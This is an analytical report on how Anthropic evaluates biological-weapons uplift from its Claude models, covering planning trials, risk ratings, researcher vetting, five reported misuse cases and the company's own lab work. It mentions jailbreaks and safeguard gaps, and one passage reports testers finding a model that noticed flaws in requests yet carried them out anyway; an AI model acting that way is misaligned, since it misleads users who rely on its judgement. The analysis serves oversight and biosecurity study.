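Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold partly by testing what people can plan with it. Such trials are the best public evidence of how large the danger is, which matters to scientists who find the safeguards too strict as well as critics who find the promises too weak. The trials suggest that Claude makes people's written plans considerably better. But in the largest trial in which novices did the laboratory work, language models did not help more of them finish it.

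### The trial behind the ASL-3 decision

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten novices draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It hired them through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply workers to AI companies, and gave them up to two days. A control group could use only the internet, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

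| Help available | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

The gap between the first and last rows is large, even for groups this small. But every participant made critical failures, including those who had Opus 4. A plan can score 63% and still fail at an essential step, so the 2.53 is a ratio of scores, not chances of success. Amodei wrote that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. If he was referring to this trial, he claimed more than it showed. He may have been referring instead to the probabilistic model that Anthropic used to turn such scores into real-world estimates.

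Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and five times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic switched on the stricter protections anyway because the result was close. The trial could not have shown a fivefold uplift, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 over three days and thought that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that its errors would still have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and two older Claude models each beat them on 18, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own on chemical weapons and relied on analysis by the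 UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart.

Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards was therefore a precaution. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025) started from this decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* and asked whether such evaluations capture the real danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

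### What the February 2026 Risk Report rested on

By February 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was Opus 4.6. In its first Risk Report under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It had not repeated the human tests (the planning trial and Deloitte's three-day test) for Opus 4.6, and instead listed the Opus 4 results, which were nine months old by then.

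Anthropic saves its expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the ASL-3 protections. This approach makes sense for deciding whether to switch the protections on, but it left Anthropic without a measurement of how much more its best model could help a novice than Opus 4 had. The automated tests could not provide that measurement, because Opus 4.6 already beat the human baseline on all four laboratory-knowledge tasks Anthropic used.

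The "very low" rating depended more on the safeguards than on any weakness in the model. Anthropic expects a novice to need guidance across dozens of questions over weeks or months, which would require a jailbreak that kept working and did not make the answers much worse. Anthropic said it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025, so it thought few attackers could get that kind of help.

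This argument is reasonable but has weaknesses, two of which Anthropic pointed out. It was less confident that its safeguards would be enough if a novice could get a usable plan from a single session, and it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that its paid testers found. A third weakness became known only in August. The contractor gap that The Next Web reported had still been open in February, so the rating relied on a protection that was partly missing.

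Anthropic assessed the risk from novel weapons separately and rated it low "but with substantial uncertainty". For a catastrophe to happen, a well-resourced group would have to try to make such a weapon, succeed, and release it. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It also thought Opus 4.6 could not yet give such a group substantial help. The model scored 60% on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, compared with 14% for people with doctorates, but the experts who tested it found that it rarely produced original ideas.

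Anthropic had removed some material from the training data to make the model less dangerous, which probably lowered its scores a little. The company warned that someone who stole the weights could undo this with further training.

In February, Anthropic also doubted that it should block everything relevant to novel weapons, because doing so could hold back useful research. It was unclear whether any way of making the risk very low would justify that harm to society. Four months later, it released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. The two models it tested in between largely explain the change.

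### Mythos Preview and the specialists

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was Anthropic's first model above the Opus line. Anthropic ran new trials for it with people who had doctorates in biology but no weapons background. In the most informative trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

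| Help available | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Those who used Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

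The Opus rows show how noisy these numbers are. Users of Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than users of the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its hours over four days, while the later groups had only three. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger than the gap between the Opus groups, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The last row is more worrying because the model did about as well without a biologist as with one, which suggests that the biologists added little to the written work.

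Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Several experts found that the model helped most in areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field. The same problem affects any trial that asks users how helpful a model was.

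Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. But it conceded that on "a very literal reading" of the policy, this model and many others already gave significant help to the groups it covers by making them more productive in general. Anthropic said it would probably revise the wording to match what it had meant, and did so in May. Its disclosure of the problem weeks earlier supports its account of the change, but also means that models had arguably crossed the old threshold as written.

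### How close Mythos 5 came

Before the June launch of Fable 5, Anthropic tested the underlying model, Mythos 5, without safeguards. It treated the model as having crossed the threshold for known weapons, although it found this hard to determine with full confidence. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

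The strongest evidence that the model was near the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in using language models, and each team designed a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the generalists' teams had beaten all three specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

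If a generalist with Claude can match a leading specialist, Claude can replace the specialist, which is what the novel-weapons threshold is about. But the exercise had only six teams and no group without Claude, so it cannot show how the generalists would have compared with the specialists without it. The 72.5-day figure is an estimate by people who did not do the work. The plans existed only on paper, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not test whether any of the designs would work.

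In another trial, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophe with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but all five plans had critical gaps. Testers also found that the model often noticed a flaw in a request and carried it out anyway. Anthropic considered the model unqualified as a substitute for a top specialist, mainly because of such poor judgement and its shortage of original ideas.

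Even so, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". This would have met the threshold as worded before May if the weapon was destructive enough, so the revision probably determined whether Mythos 5 met the threshold. Anthropic added the wide biology filter anyway.

The filter does not protect against theft of the model. Anthropic said that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, but it did not believe that states were making this a priority. For states, the group most able to build a novel weapon, the low rating therefore depends partly on their not trying very hard to steal the model.

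### What "significant uplift" means

Anthropic wrote on 7 August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" and could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. This is blunter than the June system card, in which Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed even the threshold for known weapons.

The evidence for the statement is fairly good when the malicious actor is a trained biologist. The experts who tested Mythos 5 said it was the strongest model they had evaluated, and several said it did work for which they would otherwise have hired a consultant. There is much less evidence about novices, because every team in the biology trials that June included someone with a doctorate. The planning trial with novices dates from Opus 4.

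The trials also cannot show that Anthropic's other claim is true, that an attacker could not get the same help elsewhere, because they compare Claude only with internet searches or older Claude models. To test that claim, Anthropic would have to run the trials with its competitors' current models too.

A week later, Anthropic published its August Risk Report. According to Webull, a share-trading site that carries financial news, it rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones. A model can give significant uplift while the risk stays low, because uplift is about what an attacker could do with the unguarded model, and risk also depends on how many people try and whether the safeguards stop them. The ratings have crept upwards all the same:

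| Date | Most capable model assessed | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Low but not negligible | Low, but higher than for any earlier model |

In June, Anthropic changed its rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", yet in the same document it described its analysis and conclusions as very similar to February's. It did not define either label with numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change was a small adjustment or a tenfold increase.

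### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, treating it as having crossed the threshold for known weapons and judging that it had not crossed the one for novel weapons. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4, and those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model's help as equal or lower.

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished the task without the model. Together, the two exercises suggest that Claude closes most of the gap between generalists and specialists on a planning task, and that the generalists' clear win in June was partly luck.

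Anthropic also had its own STEM fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model. Graders rated the results only marginally feasible. Across all the tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others tended to carry them into their work. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, which a novice would find harder to notice.

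These tests may understate what Mythos 5.1 could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards. The testers used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse, and Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the released one. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, urged Anthropic to run larger human trials, work with other organisations to develop new tests for novel weapons, and commission independent risk assessments. Larger trials would help most, because one unusually good biologist can change the conclusion of a trial with five or six teams.

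Anthropic has since released version 5.2. On the product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company warns in general terms that people could misuse the model's biological abilities to create weapons. This is consistent with how it treated versions 5 and 5.1.

### From a written plan to the bench

The trials described so far ended with a written document. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices worked in a physical laboratory, the largest and longest trial of its kind. Some participants could use language models that were current in mid-2025 and the others could not. The models did not raise the share of people who completed the tasks in the time available, but they made it easier for novices to get started and helped them get further through the procedures.

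Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn more by watching and practising than by reading. Examples include keeping a sample free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A grader who reads a plan can check whether it mentions these steps, but not whether the author can carry them out.

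A model can improve a plan a lot and still not change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a project has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is about 11%. If a model raises the chance for every step to 90%, the total rises to about 35%. But if one step depends on manual skill that the novice manages only one time in twenty, even perfect advice on the other nine cannot raise the total above 5%. The trial's results look like this second case, since people got further and then got stuck.

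In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier, and worry that safety assessments that rely on this barrier create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can teach himself difficult practical work. But growing living things takes different skills from mixing chemicals, and a randomised trial is better evidence about typical novices than one man's success. The risk, however, comes from exceptional people, and a trial of ordinary volunteers with a fixed deadline could easily miss the rare person who would keep at it for a year.

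Anthropic has not taken a position on how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. It noted in 2025 that experts generally thought such knowledge important but that some thought its role as a barrier was overstated, and it paid for longer studies to investigate the question. In February it mentioned a laboratory trial, possibly this one, and called the results ambiguous.

The trial is also out of date. Its participants used models from mid-2025, around the time of Opus 4, and Anthropic has since released several stronger generations. These models may be better at working out why an experiment failed, which is where a beginner most needs help. The null result may or may not still hold for Fable 5.

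Most other research is done on computers, which is quicker and safer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy worked on written tasks over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on coding tasks. The eight benchmarks included a virology test that Anthropic also uses. This kind of study can show whether a model lets a beginner answer like an expert, but it doesn't test laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

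The gap between planning and doing matters much less for a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills. Such a person may still lack time or knowledge of a neighbouring field, and Anthropic's testers found the models good at saving time and supplying that knowledge. So the current models may be giving the most dangerous help to people who are already competent. The original ASL-3 protections are poorly suited to this risk because Anthropic designed them mainly against large numbers of amateurs, and the risk is a good reason for the wider filter on Fable 5.

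### How much more Fable offers than Opus

The wider filter adds little protection unless Opus is clearly less useful to an attacker than Fable. In the April protocol trial, biologists had about a third fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. This is the best direct evidence that such a gap can exist, although Anthropic has since replaced both models.

Newer models have been tested on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images that SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Human experts score 22% on average. When Fable 5 came out in June, its underlying model, Mythos 5, scored 56%, and its fallback, Opus 4.8, scored 47%. Opus 5, the later fallback, scored 59% on the same version of the test, slightly above Mythos 5. On an updated version, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

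A blocked user, whether legitimate or an attacker, now loses very little virology knowledge. A knowledge test is a crude measure of research ability, which was the concern that led Anthropic to introduce the filter, but the research tests don't show a clear gap between the models either. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in two of the five set-ups that tested predicting how a virus's shell will assemble, the skill Anthropic cited when it launched the filter. Anthropic still classes Opus 5 as the weaker model and gives it lighter safeguards. Repeating the protocol trial to compare Mythos with Opus 5 would show much more directly whether that is justified.

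People who try to misuse Claude have mostly used its weaker models. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers biological misuse among other harms, all but one of the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, though Fable had been available for only the last few months of the period. If Opus 5 is about as useful as these tests suggest, the narrower weapons classifiers on the Opus models provide most of the protection against attackers, and the wide filter on Fable inconveniences biologists and adds only a little safety.

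## Whether vetting researchers can tell medicine from weapons work

Many of the trained biologists who could get the most help from Anthropic's best models in making a weapon also have the best reasons to use those models for medicine. Since September, Anthropic's answer has been the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which gives vetted researchers access with fewer blocks. Vetting can establish who people are, where they work and whether anyone there supervises them, but it is much worse at establishing what their research is for. Five cases in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), show how hard this is to judge, even for investigators who can read a researcher's messages.

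### How the verification programme works

Anthropic opened the LSVP on 17 September 2026. It checks the credentials, security and ethics oversight of organisations that apply. Credentials show the applicants have the training and jobs they claim. Security matters because whoever controls a vetted account gets looser safeguards, which makes the account worth stealing. Ethics oversight means someone other than the researcher has had a chance to object to the project.

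An organisation that passes can receive a grant for Standard Use or for High-risk Use. Each grant covers particular models and must be renewed after a set period. Renewal is useful because staff leave and projects change, so a laboratory that deserved access last year may be doing different work now. Having two kinds of grant should also let Anthropic help an ordinary drug project without allowing the research that worries it most.

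A US government review limits High-risk Use of Mythos, so Anthropic does not decide alone who gets the most permissive grant on its most capable model. This is sensible, because the government may know things about an institution that a company cannot find out, such as whether it has quietly worked for a foreign army. But no law obliges Anthropic to run the programme.

The government had already intervened in June, when it abruptly barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners".

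Anthropic continues to monitor researchers after approving them. Under a rule in force since 9 June, it keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The rule mainly affects organisations whose contracts had let them use Claude without Anthropic storing anything. This is a drawback for drug companies, because their prompts may describe molecules they have not yet patented.

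Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers can now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. If vetted biologists can use this option, it removes one reason for drug companies to stay away. It also makes investigations harder unless Anthropic can still get the records quickly, because a customer under suspicion would hold the evidence.

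Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the programme as "recently expanded" and invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has a trusted access programme for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. OpenAI also describes a special access programme for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Before admitting an institution, it considers governance, biosafety and security controls, and the intended use. Its models then give more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still block help with weaponisation, and the company continues to monitor for abuse.

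The two companies therefore take much the same approach. They check the institution, loosen the filter and keep monitoring its use. Each also relies partly on the other's checks, because an applicant rejected by one can try the other. Anthropic shared its findings from one of the September cases with other AI companies. Sharing the names of rejected applicants would be a natural next step, but a wrongly rejected laboratory would then lose access everywhere.

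### What the checks can establish

The most reliable benefit of vetting is that it makes bans more effective. In one of the September cases, Anthropic banned every account associated with a group of users, and the operator returned within days. A verified university cannot easily reappear under another name, and it has a reputation to protect. Its staff also know that Anthropic can trace their questions to them.

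Credentials are more ambiguous. A doctorate in virology is evidence that someone has a good reason to ask about viruses, but also that they have the skill to use the answer. In Anthropic's own trials, the clearest signs of dangerous help appeared among participants with doctorates. A check that admits doctorate holders and excludes novices therefore keeps out the people who would probably fail to make a weapon anyway.

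The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are a warning that vetting can fail. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, nearly any vetting scheme would have admitted the attacker, because he had excellent credentials, a secure workplace and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax.

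Scientists who would misuse their access are very rare, and a vetting scheme that admits one among thousands of good ones may still be worth having. But Anthropic has to keep monitoring the people it trusts, and be able to notice when a respectable scientist starts asking about something outside their project.

Institutions also vary in how well they supervise their staff. A large university usually has a biosafety committee, lawyers and an office that deals with export rules. A new company may have none of these, even if its work is harmless and its scientists are excellent. If Coefficient Bio had applied in early 2026, a reviewer would have had little to go on except the founders' careers, because the company was tiny and secretive. If Anthropic relies heavily on institutional oversight, it will favour universities and big drug companies over startups like Coefficient Bio.

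Even a good institution cannot vouch equally well for everyone who works there. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* describes a discounted subscription plan in which the head of a laboratory is verified and can then add the other researchers. This is reasonable for a plan that gives biologists only Opus models, but for High-risk Use of Mythos it would mean relying on a busy professor's judgement of each new student.

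Anthropic's own record is a reason for caution. Until April, contractors used Claude without biological classifiers, and Anthropic relied on vendors to vet them. The LSVP looks much more careful than that vetting, but the lapse shows how easily a company can treat someone as vetted because another organisation was supposed to have vetted them.

### The five cases

Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. It selected the cases as notable examples, so they are not typical of how biologists use Claude. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. All five researchers or groups either had hidden who they were or worked in, or for institutions in, places where Anthropic does not offer its models.

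| Research | Model Anthropic names | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a mosquito-borne virus, with the work planned at a military institute | None | Classifiers blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research papers and similar documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Mostly clerical help with planning, data analysis and writing |
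| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Opus 5 | A complete draft of a grant application, in about an hour |
| Venom molecules as possible medicines | None | Help with a catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | None | Help with the research and with quarterly progress reports |

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It is still banning new accounts connected with the first case.

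The classifiers worked best on the two projects that aimed to make a virus more dangerous. In the first, they blocked the grant application, which led Anthropic to investigate. In the second, on bird flu, Anthropic says the classifiers kept the work off its stronger models. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave only limited help.

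The other three projects went ahead largely without blocks. Anthropic says this was by design for the toxins, because it built those classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The researchers were experts working on new molecules that could become either drugs or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm, and that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

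That conclusion suits Anthropic, which launched such a programme the same month. It is mostly right about classifiers, but Anthropic claims more than the evidence supports. The evidence shows that classifiers are not enough for this work, but that alone does not show that vetting will be enough.

The poxvirus case also shows a limit of the LSVP. Opus 5, which ordinary customers can use without vetting, wrote the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. It performs about as well as Mythos on several of Anthropic's biology tests. Strict checks on who may use Mythos do little to control work that Opus 5 can do well enough.

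### Weapons work or ordinary science

Experts disagreed about what Anthropic had found. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, called the cases chilling examples of state weapons work. Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefence programme at George Mason University, said the cases cannot establish a link to a weapons programme.

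The cases offer a fair amount of support for Weber. Four of the five were connected to a state through a military institute, a state-associated laboratory or public research funding. In the first, the researchers were presented as civilians, although the work was to take place at the military institute. In the last, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. For the venom project, international assessments had already raised concerns about the country's interest in the same class of toxins. US intelligence agencies also think several states probably have offensive programmes, so it would not be surprising if some of their scientists used Claude.

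But each of these facts also has an ordinary explanation. Governments pay for a large share of biological research everywhere. Armies, including the US Army, study dangerous germs to protect their soldiers. The mosquito-borne virus has no licensed treatment, so civilian scientists have good reason to study it. Researchers sometimes describe unpublished work vaguely because they fear competitors, although it is odd to do this in a report to their own funder.

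Hiding one's location from Anthropic may be weak evidence of weapons work, because scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve have to do it to use Claude at all, whether they work on weapons or breast cancer. If nearly everyone who uses Claude in those countries hides their location, doing so does little to identify which of them are dangerous. Concealing the subject of the research is more suspicious, because the regional ban does not explain it.

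The Biological Weapons Convention makes the problem harder because it bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than particular experiments on dangerous germs. Whether a country has broken the treaty therefore often depends on its purpose. Large-scale production without a medical use, or work on ways to spread the agent, would be strong evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic describes neither in any of the five cases.

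Based on what Anthropic has published, Koblentz is right. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Outsiders can't investigate further because the company withheld the details they would need. It had a decent reason, since naming working scientists could put them in danger. Weber may still be right about one or more of the projects, and a government with other intelligence could be able to tell.

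The disagreement matters less for access than for diplomacy. Accusing a country of breaking a treaty requires strong proof, but a company can reasonably refuse a laboratory its best biology model on much weaker evidence, because a refusal does not accuse anyone of a crime. However, applying a low standard to thousands of applicants could turn away many people who have done nothing wrong.

### How the five would have fared as applicants

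If these researchers had applied to the LSVP honestly, most would presumably have failed because of their location. A more revealing case would be the same proposals coming from a respected university in Boston.

The venom project would probably have had little trouble with vetting, because it had an explicit medical goal and the blood pressure drug captopril began with snake venom. The poxvirus proposal, which aimed to find out what makes a virus less harmful, could pass as research towards a vaccine. The bird flu project would have caused more argument, and working at a reputable institution would not have settled it. In 2011, American and Dutch teams with US government funding did similar research, and scientists argued fiercely about whether anyone should do it or publish it. The teams were open about their purpose, but many critics objected that the knowledge itself was dangerous.

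Vetting would have helped more with the other two. A reviewer who checked where the mosquito-borne virus work would be done would have found the military institute before Claude answered anything. Someone applying to redesign toxins would have had to explain which ones, and refusing to say would have been a good reason to reject the application. A human reviewer can ask follow-up questions and call a colleague, while a classifier has only the text it receives.

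Vetting can catch lies about checkable facts, such as an employer, a funder or a laboratory's location. It can also catch people who evade questions. It does little when a researcher truthfully describes a project that is useful for medicine and someone else later uses the results for a weapon.

Even researchers may not know whether their work is for medicine or weapons. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, its second-in-command before he defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose of their work only after a promotion. These scientists could have answered every question about their intentions honestly and passed, while the person whose intentions mattered was several levels above them and would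 never have been vetted.

The Soviet case supports giving more weight to institutions and governments than to individuals. It also supports the US review of High-risk Use, since intelligence agencies are more likely than Anthropic to know what a foreign ministry does with its scientists' results. But those agencies are quite fallible, and Biopreparat stayed largely hidden from Western governments for years.

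### Scientists in excluded countries

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and in May it banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its policy on supported regions. The same policy would have applied to a colleague in the same building who was using Claude to study malaria.

There are probably many such colleagues. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not publish how many fell into each group, and the search covers only activity that Anthropic could detect.

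Sorting the 35 projects one by one would work badly if weapons work is rare. Suppose exactly one served a weapons programme, and a careful reviewer had a 90% chance of catching it but wrongly suspected one in five civilian projects. The reviewer would probably flag the weapons project, along with about seven civilian ones. Anthropic avoids this problem by excluding all 35, but it says "most" are ordinary civilian projects, so at least 18 of those lose access.

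There is a serious argument for excluding them anyway. Anthropic would struggle to inspect a laboratory in a country where it does not operate, and a scientist there may be unable to refuse if the government demands the results. Even a sincere promise to use the model only for medicine therefore gives less assurance.

Excluding researchers loses information as well as medicine. Anthropic points out that researchers sometimes reveal valuable secrets in their conversations with Claude, as the toxin researcher did in the progress reports, and that this can give governments early warning. Once Anthropic bans them, they may move to another company's model, where nobody may be monitoring them. Anthropic can hardly let suspected weapons scientists keep using Claude so that it can watch them, but it will learn less about their work as it gets better at keeping them out.

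Location is also a crude measure of loyalty. The June order went further than Anthropic's own regional rule because it restricted people by nationality. American laboratories employ many foreign nationals, and a British or Indian postdoctoral researcher in Boston would have lost access while an American colleague in the same laboratory kept it. If the government's review of High-risk Use also relied on nationality, it would exclude a good part of the workforce that the programme is supposed to help.

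## Whether the policy covers Anthropic's own laboratory and drug research

Since September, outside scientists who want to use Anthropic's best models for sensitive biology have had to show that their organisation is secure and that someone reviews the ethics of their research. The day after that scheme opened, Reuters reported that Anthropic had built its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had also begun developing drugs. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) applies to the models that such work improves, but it has no rules for the laboratory, and it limits how Anthropic's own scientists use those models only if interpreted generously.

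### From research tools to its own drugs

In June, two months after the Coefficient Bio deal, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a platform that combines databases, laboratory tools and computing power that researchers normally use through dozens of separate programs. According to MedCity News (2026), a scientist can give it a single instruction, such as "screen for a promising drug compound", and it carries out the analysis by itself.

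At the launch event, Anthropic also announced drug programmes of its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reported that they would target diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable and focus on preclinical work, the stage before anyone tests a drug in people. Anthropic said this suited its mission and that firsthand experience would help it build better models and tools for the rest of the industry, so the programmes are also a way of making Claude better at biology.

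Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, said AI could cut drug development time from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. He is not a neutral forecaster, because he sits on Anthropic's board.

Drug companies are important customers for Anthropic. *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported from the prospectus that nine of the world's ten largest drug companies had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September. On 16 September, the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk announced a collaboration with Anthropic that will begin with tests of Claude Science on selected research tasks. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) noted that Novo Nordisk disclosed no financial terms.

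EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* raised the possibility that Anthropic would compete with these customers. Anthropic denies competing with them. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, took the denial as a hint that Anthropic might license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself.

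The two people who told Reuters about the laboratory said customers might worry about what Anthropic could learn from them. That worry could also become a biosecurity problem, because Anthropic catches some misuse by keeping and examining what users send, and a drug company has more reason to resist this if Anthropic is developing drugs too.

### Anthropic's account of the laboratory

Kauderer-Abrams, the head of life sciences, confirmed the laboratory's existence to Reuters on 15 September. He said that Anthropic, like a typical biotech company, runs some experiments in its own facilities and others at outside partners. He said that some work goes much faster in-house and that the goal is "to operate at the largest possible scale". He also said that life sciences was already one of Anthropic's biggest areas of investment by staff and resources.

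A spokesperson later said that the laboratory was not for drug discovery specifically, and declined to elaborate. The most likely alternative is that Anthropic uses the laboratory to test Claude and make it better at biology. 刘 points out that Anthropic's own research gives it real experimental results for this purpose.

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic wanted Claude to direct robots that carry out experiments with limited human intervention. The spokesperson said the company considered human oversight essential for safety, and Kauderer-Abrams said this kind of automation was in its "very early innings". In August, Anthropic released the Model Hardware Standard, a protocol that lets Claude control laboratory equipment. Deutscher says a model can use it to find and fix errors in an experiment and to write scripts that coordinate several instruments. Outside institutions are already testing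 it.

The protocol may matter more for weapons risk than the laboratory does. In the large laboratory trial, language models did not increase the number of novices who finished, probably in part because much of the work takes manual skill. Equipment that Claude can operate would reduce the need for that skill for anyone with access to it. Few people have access today, and the owners can check what the machines are making. But the trial's result will become less reassuring as automated laboratories become more common.

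Little is public about what Coefficient's staff have done since April. Reuters reported that Anthropic had confirmed the acquisition and that the deal would help it build tools for drug development, which fits the founders' background in computational design. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether any of Coefficient's staff work in the wet lab or on its own drugs.

### Mithril Medicine and the mice

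Anthropic's second biology purchase is much better documented than its first. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine in July for an undisclosed price and announced the deal on 27 October. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. The company also had part-time scientific advisers and funding from the venture capital firm Atlas Venture. Eleven outside laboratories did the experiments. Tranbarger used Claude to draft emails, organise contracts, track progress, sort data and help plan the next experiments.

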